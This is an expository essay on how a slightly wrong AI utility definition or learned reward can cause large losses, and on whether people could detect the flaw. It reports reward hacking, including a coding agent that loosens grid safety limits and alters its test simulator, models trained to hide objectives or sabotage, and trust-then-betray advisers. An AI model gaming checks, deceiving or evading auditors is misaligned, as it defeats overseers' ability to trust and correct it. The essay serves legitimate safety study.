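Because every fixed definition of utility seems to go wrong somewhere, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI works out what people would choose if they knew more and thought better, and takes that as its goal. In *The Friendly AI Game*, ArisKatsaris summarised it as what people would choose if they were as smart and knowledgeable as the AI. The proposal extends Harsanyi's informed preferences from one person's choices to humanity's future. If wiser people would reject the automata and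 the jar, the AI would too.

The players still disagreed about whose wishes the AI should extrapolate. One expected the builders to choose themselves, since they could predict their own wishes better than humanity's and might want to exclude ideas they considered dangerous. ArisKatsaris wanted everyone included. Another player pointed out that in theory the choice might not matter to a person who cares about others, because an AI that extrapolated only that person's wishes would discover this concern and act on it. But an AI with only an approximate method could miss the concern, so it would do better to consult everyone.

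The method of improvement also involves choices. Learning which drug cures pneumonia is a simple correction, but a person who has "grown" wiser may also have a different character. ArisKatsaris described the result as perfect by the standards of a more intelligent and saner humanity. Another player replied that calling someone "sane" can hide a judgement about which preferences are acceptable. The AI also needs a rule for combining the wishes of people who still disagree after this reflection.

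The builders could forbid certain results in advance. One player, who worried that the extrapolation might endorse fundamentalist religion, argued that people who are certain it would reject a result lose nothing by forbidding that result, while people who refuse to forbid it must think it might be accepted and must be willing to live with it. But each prohibition uses present-day judgement to settle a question that the method was supposed to leave open, and it could be a mistake that wiser people would have corrected.

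### An error or a discovery?

Suppose the oracle recommends a world like Z. People might conclude that its definition of utility is broken, or that they have learned something about ethics. Huemer takes the second view of the Repugnant Conclusion. He argues that A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains a point and the new people have lives worth living. He also argues that Z is better than A+ because its total and average utility are both higher and everyone is equal. If both claims are true, then Z is better than A.

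Parfit knew a very similar argument and kept looking for a way to avoid its conclusion. He suggested that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, might make the world worse even if it greatly benefited people who were badly off. That would stop the argument from A to Z at its first steps. But it would also require an oracle to rank keeping Mozart's music above helping those people, and since Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, it is hard to say where the special protection should stop. Parfit admitted that the view sometimes seemed "crazy" to him.

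Huemer offers five signs that an intuition needs revising: it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, some bias could explain it, several independent arguments count against it, little else supports it, and the opposite view has a simple explanation. He thinks the intuition against Z shows all five. People who compare A and Z tend to imagine living in each, which ignores how many more people get to live in Z, and they can't really picture the difference between a million people and a billion.

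The same signs are less conclusive for the happiness automata. The happiness definition is simple, which counts in its favour, but many ordinary cases, including Nozick's deceived father, support the intuition against the automata. Someone could reasonably accept Z as a discovery and still reject compulsory bliss as an error.

These signs can expose some mistakes. Nobody defends killing unhappy people to raise the average, so an oracle that recommended it would almost certainly be working from a badly worded definition. The signs help less where informed people disagree, as Parfit and Huemer do. The oracle's recommendation adds no evidence for either side, because it only follows from the view someone built into the definition. A persuasive presentation wouldn't settle the matter either, though people in prase's story accept the automata partly because of the oracle's neat PowerPoint slides.

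Accepting a surprising conclusion also doesn't commit anyone to carrying it out. Huemer ranks worlds only "with respect to utility" and sets aside justice, freedom and knowledge. Parfit asked which outcome is better, not what anyone may do to bring it about. So a philosopher who believes Z is better than A can still object to a government that forces people to have children. An oracle that defines utility as total wellbeing alone can account for that objection only by counting the unhappiness the force would cause.

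## When does a small error in the definition cause a large loss?

Respectable theories of utility disagree, so even a careful team could give the oracle a slightly wrong definition. The harm depends on the kind of small error. A definition that is nearly right about every possible outcome does little damage, but one that is wrong about only a few outcomes, or leaves out only one of the things people value, can lead to the worst result available.

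### When the error is small everywhere

Regret is the value people lose by choosing the plan that the utility definition ranks highest instead of the best plan. If the definition's score for every outcome is within *e* points of what the outcome is worth, the regret is at most 2*e*.

The proof is short. Call the best plan *b* and the recommended plan *r*, and write *U* for a plan's expected score and *V* for its expected worth. Averaging over outcomes cannot enlarge the error, so each plan's score is also within *e* of its worth. Therefore

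*V*(*r*) ≥ *U*(*r*) − *e* ≥ *U*(*b*) − *e* ≥ *V*(*b*) − 2*e*.

The middle step holds because the oracle recommended *r*, so *r* must score at least as high as *b*.

If the definition's score for each plan is off by at most *e*, people who follow the oracle's advice can lose almost 2*e*. For example, if *e* is 5, the definition might score the best plan at 75 when it is worth 80, and another plan at 76 when it is worth 71. The oracle would then recommend the second plan, and people who follow its advice would lose 9 points. An error that raises every score by the same amount does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

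The guarantee applies only if the definition is close to correct on every outcome the oracle might choose, including those nobody has experienced. In the earlier example of a government with three plans, the definition was wrong by 0 points on the first plan, 3 on the second and 70 on the third. An official who had checked only the first two would have expected to lose at most 6 points, but the third plan led to a loss of 52.

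### Errors on rare outcomes

People are more likely to know a definition's average error than its largest error, but a low average error doesn't rule out a large loss. Suppose a definition scores 999 of 1,000 outcomes correctly, and the best of these is worth 95 points. It gives the remaining outcome, a disaster worth 0, a score of 100. The average error is only 0.1 points, but following the definition means choosing the disaster over the best outcome, a loss of 95 points. An outcome that makes up a share *s* of the cases can have an error 1/*s* times the average.

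Maximisation tends to find the outcomes that a flawed definition overrates, because the oracle looks for the highest score. Underrating an outcome is less dangerous. Underrating a disaster doesn't change the advice, and if the definition underrates only the best plan, the oracle recommends the next-best one.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a question. Two answers, worth 0.9 and 0.6, each appear 49% of the time, and a rare third answer, worth 0.4, appears 2% of the time. A flawed scoring rule that also rewards an irrelevant feature gives them scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. The rare answer gets the highest score although it is the worst, even though the rule looks useful because score and worth have a correlation of about 0.88 across the model's usual output.

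*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves how little error is enough to cause a large loss. In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. If the AI's values match theirs except that it scores the crash at 1, it will cause the crash. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so with 20 switches a single wrong score among 1,048,576 could cause a crash.

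In a world that varies continuously, the AI's values might be allowed to differ from people's by more than a small tolerance only on a tiny share of outcomes. However small the tolerance and the share are, some set of values meets both limits and still leads a powerful enough optimiser to the outcome people like least. The proof constructs such a set by adding a thin spike to people's own values at that outcome.

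These proofs show that harmful definitions exist, but not how often anyone would write one. Cross and colleagues accept that their spike is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural definitions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Leaving something out of the definition is a more ordinary mistake.

### Leaving out something people value

Suppose people value three things, and devoting amounts *a*, *b* and *c* of some resource to them is worth

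*V* = √*a* + √*b* + √*c*.

Because of the square roots, each further unit of a thing adds less than the one before. The utility definition omits the third thing, *c* (freedom, for example), so *U* = √*a* + √*b*. People start with 30 units and devote 5 to *a*, 5 to *b* and 10 to *c*, leaving 10 unused. The table follows a plan that first uses the unused units and then takes units from *c*.

| Stage | *a*, *b*, *c* | Score *U* | Worth *V* |
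|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 5, 10 | 4.47 | 7.63 |
| Unused units put to work | 10, 10, 10 | 6.32 | 9.49 |
| Five units taken from *c* | 12.5, 12.5, 5 | 7.07 | 9.31 |
| Nine units taken from *c* | 14.5, 14.5, 1 | 7.62 | 8.62 |
| All ten units taken from *c* | 15, 15, 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

In the first stage of the plan, the score and the worth both rise by exactly 1.85. Anyone who compared the promised benefit with the real one would find that they matched, and would have more reason to trust the oracle. The definition still contains an error, but the error is constant as long as *c* stays at 10, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

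After that the score keeps rising while the worth falls, slowly at first. Taking the first five units from *c* lowers the worth by 0.18, and taking the last unit lowers it by 0.87, half the total loss. Even so, people end up slightly better off than they started. Their regret is 1.74, because equal shares were the best they could have done.

The early gains depend on the order in which people carry out the plan. The definition gives the oracle no reason to use idle resources before taking resources from *c*. If people began by moving all ten units from *c* to *a* and *b*, the worth would drop to 6.32 at once, and they might well stop.

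The loss depends on how badly people need the last few units of what the definition omits. If the worth were simply *a* + *b* + *c*, leaving out *c* would cause no loss, since any way of using all 30 units is worth 30. With logarithms in place of square roots, the loss grows without limit as *c* approaches zero. The worth is 5.52 at the start and 6.91 with equal shares, but 5.35 when *c* is 1 and −1.49 when *c* is 0.001. Logarithms suit things that people cannot do without, such as food, because no amount of anything else makes up for having none.

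### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this kind. In their model, people's utility depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, past some point people can have more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. A machine pursues a fixed objective that covers only some of the attributes. It changes the world gradually and eventually gets as close as possible to the highest score its objective allows.

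If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could raise its score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute and giving it to an included one. The minimum may be tolerable, as it is in the example with square roots.

The main theorem adds two conditions. One is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable to people. (Mathematically, for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact.) The other is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, the machine eventually takes people below whatever level of utility they regard as intolerable, no matter which attributes the objective covers, as long as it omits at least one.

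Diminishing returns do much to make the compactness condition hold. The condition is met if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, the resources needed for an extra unit never fall close to zero, and the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they tell the system to maximise those two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

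In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks more generally when maximising a simplified measure is harmful. Cross and colleagues report that Neth finds the theorem insightful but thinks it covers too few kinds of measure. A definition could include everything people value and still be simpler than their values.

Cross and colleagues show that an AI can do serious harm even when its objective includes everything people value. They imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and, like its owners, values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weighs the two differently from the owners, it might serve as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. The AI wastes nothing, because it always ends at a point where more of one means less of the other. But every such point, including the one people like least, gets the highest score under some objective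 that rises with both.

That is again a worst case, and a wrong weight is often much less harmful than an omission. In the square-root example, if the definition gives √*c* half its proper weight, the recommended shares are about 13.3, 13.3 and 3.3, worth 9.13, and the regret is 0.36. With logarithms, halving the weight gives shares of 12, 12 and 6 and a regret of 0.15, whereas omitting the third thing made the loss unlimited. If a definition counts everything people value and allows for diminishing returns, its weights can be quite wrong before the oracle's advice becomes terrible.

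### Goodhart's law

These examples are cases of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people value once they pursue the proxy hard. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of what they value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

*Why Agent Foundations?* retells a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, it produced a great many tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel. Both measures would have been reasonable signs of a productive factory if nobody had been trying to maximise them.

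David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets tall players, but usually not the best ones.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when maximisation reaches conditions in which the usual relationship breaks down. In the example of the three resources, a higher score goes with greater worth until people have used up the idle units.
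- Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Making other answers longer does not improve them.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the proxy.

The oracle in prase's story does not want to game anything, but people might. If its plan sent money to regions that reported low happiness, for example, regional governments would have a reason to under-report happiness. Extremal Goodhart is the greater danger in the story, because a plan to maximise human utility would take the world far outside the conditions in which anyone had tested the definition. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failure is also harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because it involves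 a sharp change in behaviour.

### When one large error decides the choice

How bad regressional Goodhart can get depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the worth *V* of possible plans is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The definition's score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an error unrelated to *V*.

If the errors follow the same normal distribution as the plans' true values, a high-scoring plan is worth half its score on average. The top-scoring plan out of 1,000 is worth about 2.3, and the top-scoring plan out of a million about 3.4, so people still gain when the oracle searches more plans.

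Now suppose large errors are more common, so that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for large *x*. Among a million plans, the largest error is typically around 1,000, while the best plan is worth only about 5. The plan with the top score is almost certainly the one with the largest error, and its worth is no better than average. Searching through more plans makes the chosen plan's error larger without making the plan better.

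*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the plans' true worth, the average worth of plans scoring above a threshold approaches that of a random plan as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, that average rises without limit. Both results assume that a plan's error is unrelated to its worth.

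Under catastrophic Goodhart, the true value of the chosen option falls only to the average of all the options. For a language model, that average is an ordinary answer. For prase's oracle, the average is taken over every conceivable plan for humanity and may be far below the present state of the world. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also identifies a stronger effect. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores can be negatively correlated with true value, in which case pursuing the score makes things worse.

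If a definition omits something people value, its errors are largest where that thing is scarce, so the assumption that errors are unrelated to worth is doubtful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a way to describe different strengths of the effect without this assumption.

### Experiments with learned rewards

Developers of language models face a version of this problem. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a learned definition of utility for a narrow task, and it always contains some error.

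In their early experiments, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that the true value of every answer was known. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements and optimised against the proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original, and then fell. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating to models that could.

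A common precaution is to penalise the language model for behaving too differently from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the scores have a heavy tail. Extremely high scores are then common enough that the model can raise its average score without limit by giving high-scoring answers slightly more often. Its behaviour hardly changes by the usual measure, and its answers may be no better than before.

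They then tested whether real reward models behave this way. They ran two of them on tens of thousands of texts, some made of random fragments and some written by a language model, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because they measured the scores, not the errors. They add that future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

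Aouad and colleagues asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their mathematical model, the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The most that optimisation can gain over the original model is

*σ* · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*qM*)}).

Here *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *q* is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

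With *σ* and *q* both set to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data only from 3.9 to 5.4. The formula also gives a rough idea of how many options a learned definition can be trusted to choose among. Picking the best of *N* answers produces a divergence of about log *N* − 1, so the useful number of options grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. An oracle that searched billions of plans using a definition learned from a few hundred thousand judgements would far exceed that number.

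Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they picked the answer it scored highest from sets of up to 8,192 and recorded the best gold score reached at any set size. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks as the data grew, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

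The study measures how high quality peaks, but not how far it falls beyond the peak. Its judge was also an AI model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. The fall does not have to be dramatic. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), large models that exploit a flawed reward seldom fail at the task completely, but learn to look good under evaluation without meeting the real aim. The survey also reports that high scores go with real quality early in training, which matches the early gains in the example of the three resources.

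### How much a safe definition would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to state when a wrong objective leads to catastrophe rather than just worse answers from a chatbot. They trace the catastrophe to competence by comparing a machine that acts at random with a very capable one that pursues an arbitrary goal. A robot acting at random falls over and lies there, so the world stays much as it was. The capable machine rearranges the world to suit a goal that has nothing to do with people.

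One example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator that tests its code so that the code still passes. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about people's values an objective must contain to be safe. The limit is the product of two numbers. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among those that an arbitrary goal would produce. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable machine could bring about a given outcome in whatever world it finds itself in. If that chance is one in a million, the objective must in effect describe about a million acceptable outcomes, so that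 the machine can probably bring about at least one.

The limit is not always large. Suppose outcomes have values between −1 and 1, people need at least 0.5, an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.01, and the chance is one in a million. The formula then gives a limit of about 2.3 million bits, roughly the size of a small photograph file. The limit becomes prohibitive if acceptable outcomes are vastly rarer than this. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that there might be millions or billions of outcomes to specify.

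The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, because someone who learns that people hate famine in one country can infer that they would hate it in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value, and argue that this would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That seems too pessimistic for broad groups, because a capable machine could probably find some way to keep people fed in most of the worlds it might face, even if it couldn't bring about any particular future in detail.

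### Reasons to expect smaller losses

Sceptics can accept all of these proofs and still deny that the assumptions fit prase's story. For example, people's true utility may be bounded, so that no outcome is infinitely bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would then not apply, because it assumes that an omitted attribute can fall low enough to take utility below any level. The unlimited loss in the example with logarithms would also be impossible. But even a bounded loss can be total, and in the models of Cross and colleagues and of Marklund and colleagues, which assume bounded values, the machine can destroy nearly everything people care about.

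The oracle's options may also be too limited for maximisation to reach the extreme outcomes where the definition fails. If a constitution kept *c* from falling below 8 in the example with square roots, the oracle would recommend 11, 11 and 8, and people would lose only 0.03. This argument is strong for ordinary policy questions, where an oracle chooses among a few familiar options. It is weaker for "How do we maximise human utility?", because an answer to it may include plans that change the limits themselves.

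Another reply is that the errors have light tails, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires heavy ones. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models that score chatbot answers and found some support for this. Nobody has run a similar test on a definition of human utility, and light tails would not prevent the harm caused by leaving something essential out of the definition.

People may also carry out only part of the plan, so that the optimisation is incomplete, and this can help a great deal. If they moved halfway in a straight line from the starting point (5, 5, 10) to the recommended (15, 15, 0), they would reach (10, 10, 5), which is worth 8.56, more than either the start or the full plan. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information about people's values can improve on the starting point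 if the machine pursues it with the right amount of force. But people would have to stop in the right place. If they made only the cuts to *c* and put nothing in their place, they would be left with 4.47, which is worse than the full plan.

Another argument is that the limit on resources isn't fixed, because the oracle's advice may increase the total available. If better management doubled the total to 60 units, the flawed plan would give (30, 30, 0), worth 10.95, which is more than people could have achieved with 30 units under a perfect definition. They would still lose 2.46 compared with the best use of 60 units, but they might reasonably be glad they had asked. If utility is logarithmic, however, no amount of growth makes up for losing all of *c*.

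Finally, the objective may not stay fixed, because people may correct the definition when its results disappoint them. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of machines exploiting flawed objectives have been harmless and that designers can usually patch an objective once they see it fail. In the example with square roots, people would have to catch the decline early, but their total would have fallen by less than 2% by the time half of *c* was gone.

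## Would people notice the error before or after acting on the advice?

People might notice a flaw in the utility definition before acting, when they test the definition or read the oracle's plan. They might also notice it afterwards from the plan's results. But tests tend to cover cases in which a flawed definition works well, and the results may look good by the same flawed standard.

### Why a flawed definition passes its tests

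Before letting an oracle use a definition of utility, its builders would presumably test the definition on pairs of policies to see whether the policy people prefer scores higher. The table gives invented scores for five policies under two familiar definitions, felt happiness and satisfied informed preferences.

| Policy | Felt happiness | Informed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Treat chronic pain | 8 | 9 |
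| Supply clean water | 6 | 7 |
| Shorten hospital queues | 3 | 4 |
| Raise the tax on fuel | −1 | −2 |
| Compulsory pleasure implants | 40 | −50 |

Both definitions rank the first four policies in the same order, so they agree on all six pairs of those policies. They disagree on every pair that includes the implants, but a tester who draws cases from ordinary government policy won't include implants, so both definitions will pass the test.

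Testing more cases reduces the chance of missing the error only slowly. If the two definitions disagree on 1 case in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of including no disagreements. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 cases. But under the happiness definition, the oracle would go straight to the implants rather than sample at random.

A tester could search for the policy on which two definitions of utility differ most, but only if somebody had thought of the second definition. Testers who share the author's blind spot would not think of it. For example, slaveholders testing a definition that left out slaves might have found nothing wrong with it.

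Adding reviewers doesn't solve this problem if they all have the same blind spot. If five reviewers each independently miss 30% of errors, only about 0.24% of errors get past all five. But if each reviewer still misses 30% and 20% of all errors fall in a blind spot they share, at least 20% of errors will get past the group, however many similar reviewers join it.

### A plan too long to judge

Reading the oracle's plan is a better test than any sample of ordinary cases, because the plan shows what the definition leads to. But the plan may be too long for anyone to judge, like the one with ten thousand harmless changes in *The Friendly AI Game*. Suppose each change removes 0.01% of people's remaining privacy. A reviewer who rejects any change that removes more than 0.1% would approve all of them, and together they would remove 63% of people's privacy.

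Anyone who thought to add up the losses of privacy would find that problem. Harm that comes from a combination of changes is harder to find. Ten thousand changes form almost 50 million pairs, and checking one pair a minute without a break would take 95 years.

Another player suggested that people could approve the rules for making plans, which might be easier to understand than the details of the plans. But in prase's story, the most important of those rules is the utility definition itself, so people would again be relying on tests that the definition has already passed.

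### Asking the oracle what would happen

People may not need to find the error in the definition to reject a bad plan. They can ask the oracle what would happen if they followed the plan, and refuse if the answer repels them. The flaw in the definition doesn't affect the oracle's forecasts. If the plan included compulsory implants, for example, asking about an ordinary day under it would reveal them, and people could reject them without a theory of wellbeing.

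This is a very good reply when the error is crude, but when it is subtle, people have to ask the right question. If the definition omits something because nobody thought of it, the same people must now think to ask about it. They may still recognise a loss when they read about it, even if they could never have listed it beforehand. They could also ask an open question, such as what people alive today would hate most about the plan, which is a question of fact and doesn't require them to name what is missing.

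The answer could still be true but selective, because any description of the future leaves out almost everything. Suppose a plan has 10,000 notable consequences and people have time to read about 50. If the oracle chooses the 50 that most affect its score, it will never mention a consequence that the definition gives no weight. A random 50 would at least include that consequence one time in 200.

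Questions about future approval can also mislead people. If they ask whether the next generation will be content with the plan, the oracle might truthfully say yes because the plan will change what that generation wants. Follow-up questions about specifics, such as how many people could refuse to take part or which steps could be undone, are more reliable, but people again need to know which specifics to ask about.

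### Judging advice from a stronger player

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment on whether people can judge advice they could not have come up with. A chess player would receive advice from an AI that plays far better than they do. The player would know the odds that the AI wants them to lose, but not whether it does. Hostile advisers would be common enough that ignoring all advice would be better than following all of it, so the player could gain only by telling good advice from bad.

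Miller and colleagues use a simpler game to explain why good early advice may not help the player do this. A player opens two of many doors, and before each choice an adviser who knows what is behind every door suggests one. One door hides a great prize and another a small prize. If the first suggestion leads to the great prize, the player can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would never give away the great prize just to keep the player from the small one.

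Now suppose one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens it second. The great prize is worth 10 points, and the trap takes away 100. A hostile adviser would let the player win the prize first to gain their trust and then lead them into the trap, so good first advice no longer shows that the adviser is friendly.

The oracle in prase's story is not hostile, which gives its users one advantage over the chess player. A hostile adviser looks for bad moves that seem good to a human, whereas the oracle doesn't try to disguise the flaws in its plan. But Miller and colleagues also point out that the best chess moves can look bizarre to people. A player who rejects every strange suggestion will reject some excellent ones, and people who refuse any plan that repels them may also reject good plans.

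Miller and colleagues didn't run the experiment, but volunteers later tried a similar game with human advisers. *Deception Chess* is the organiser's account of the first game. The player, Alex, had one honest adviser and two who wanted him to lose, all stronger players than he was. He beat his computer opponent but ended the game 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers. He found evaluating suggested moves much easier than thinking of good ones, which supports the idea that people can judge a plan they could not have written.

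The details of the game are less encouraging. The deceiver Alex trusted gave mostly good advice, planning to betray him later, but never got the chance because the computer played so badly. When the honest adviser mistakenly recommended a queen move, the deceiver talked Alex out of it by inventing a danger that turned out to be real. Alex rejected another of the honest adviser's ideas because it looked suspicious.

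One game is very little evidence, and the organiser arranged only two. The gap in skill was also much smaller than the gap between people and a powerful oracle. Alex knew two of his advisers were lying and could compare three opinions, whereas people who consult a single trusted oracle would have no such warning and nothing to compare its advice with.

The people least able to judge advice may also be the most willing to take it. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) reports that novices at the board game Diplomacy accepted an AI's suggestions more readily than veterans did. That may have been sensible, since novices have more to gain from help. But everyone is a novice at planning the future of humanity, so people may accept an oracle's advice about it just as readily, even when it is flawed.

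### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Trained auditors might find an error that ordinary users would miss. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and others, teams of people investigated a language model without knowing the hidden objective researchers had given it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

AI auditors have done less well on the same task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a report from Anthropic, describes an AI investigator that found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Combining the findings of many investigators working in parallel raised the success rate to 42%.

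Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. Some models flattered every user, for example, and others slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the most effective extra tool, which tried a wide variety of prompts on the model.

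Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easy but thinking of the right one was hard. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just produced the answers the tests expected. Using one tool, the investigators saw that such a model was internally representing the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong clue, but they still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. People questioning an oracle about its plan could also fail to think of the right hypothesis, even with a relevant fact in front of them.

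Summaries can also hide evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor investigated five models with the help of an AI auditor. Three of the models sabotaged Anthropic's work and had not been trained to conceal it. The human identified all three within two hours and cleared the other two. The AI auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The AI auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them.

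Auditing a utility definition would in some ways be easier than these tests, because the oracle has no reason to conceal its definition and auditors can read it if it is written down. It would also be harder, because the auditors in these experiments knew that they were looking for something, and the researchers knew the right answer. No one knows the correct definition of human utility, so auditors who found something odd in the oracle's definition might still disagree about whether it was an error.

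### How facts persuade people

Even people who ask good questions may end up agreeing with a bad plan. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, then rated their agreement again.

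The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policies, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

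In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and an AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached to compete with it.

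People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

The oracle in prase's story would make no false claims, but many true ones might be just as persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems to persuade people by giving them information, and an oracle that answered forty follow-up questions would also give people a lot of information. Asking questions to check a plan could therefore make people more confident in it, even if none of the answers address the flaw. These experiments don't test this, and an oracle that only answers questions may well be less persuasive than an AI arguing for one side.

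The effects also faded. Among people who rated the policies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. People who waited before acting on an oracle's plan might therefore recover most of their original doubts, unless they kept consulting the oracle. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

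### Recognising the harm afterwards

Once people act on a plan, they can judge it by its results. But the early results may be good even if the definition of utility is flawed, and the harm may take years to appear. Suppose a plan starts with 1% of the population and doubles its reach every year, and so covers everyone within seven years. If the harm takes ten years to develop, the earliest participants will notice it about three years after everyone else has joined.

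Official figures might not reveal the harm either. A government that adopted a definition of utility would probably measure its progress by the same definition. If the definition counted only felt happiness, each annual report would correctly show that happiness had risen as the oracle predicted. Critics might say that people had lost their independence, but no official figure would measure that loss. People could therefore mistake the reports for an independent test of the oracle's advice.

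The plan may also change the people who judge it. Suppose 90% of people would object to a plan at the start if they understood it, and each year a tenth of the remaining objectors come to accept it. After six years the objectors are a minority, at about 48%, and by the tenth year, when the harm appears, only 31% still object. A referendum held then would approve the plan, but the result wouldn't show whether people had discovered its merits or lost sight of its faults.

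The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed suggests that a single conversation rarely changes people this much. But a plan for all of society could have more lasting effects, because it could change how children grow up or, as in prase's version, change people's brains.

People may also notice the harm too late to undo it. A government can repeal a bad tax within a year but can't bring back an extinct species. The happiness automata in prase's story could not recover either, because they would not want to.

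### When people did expose the error

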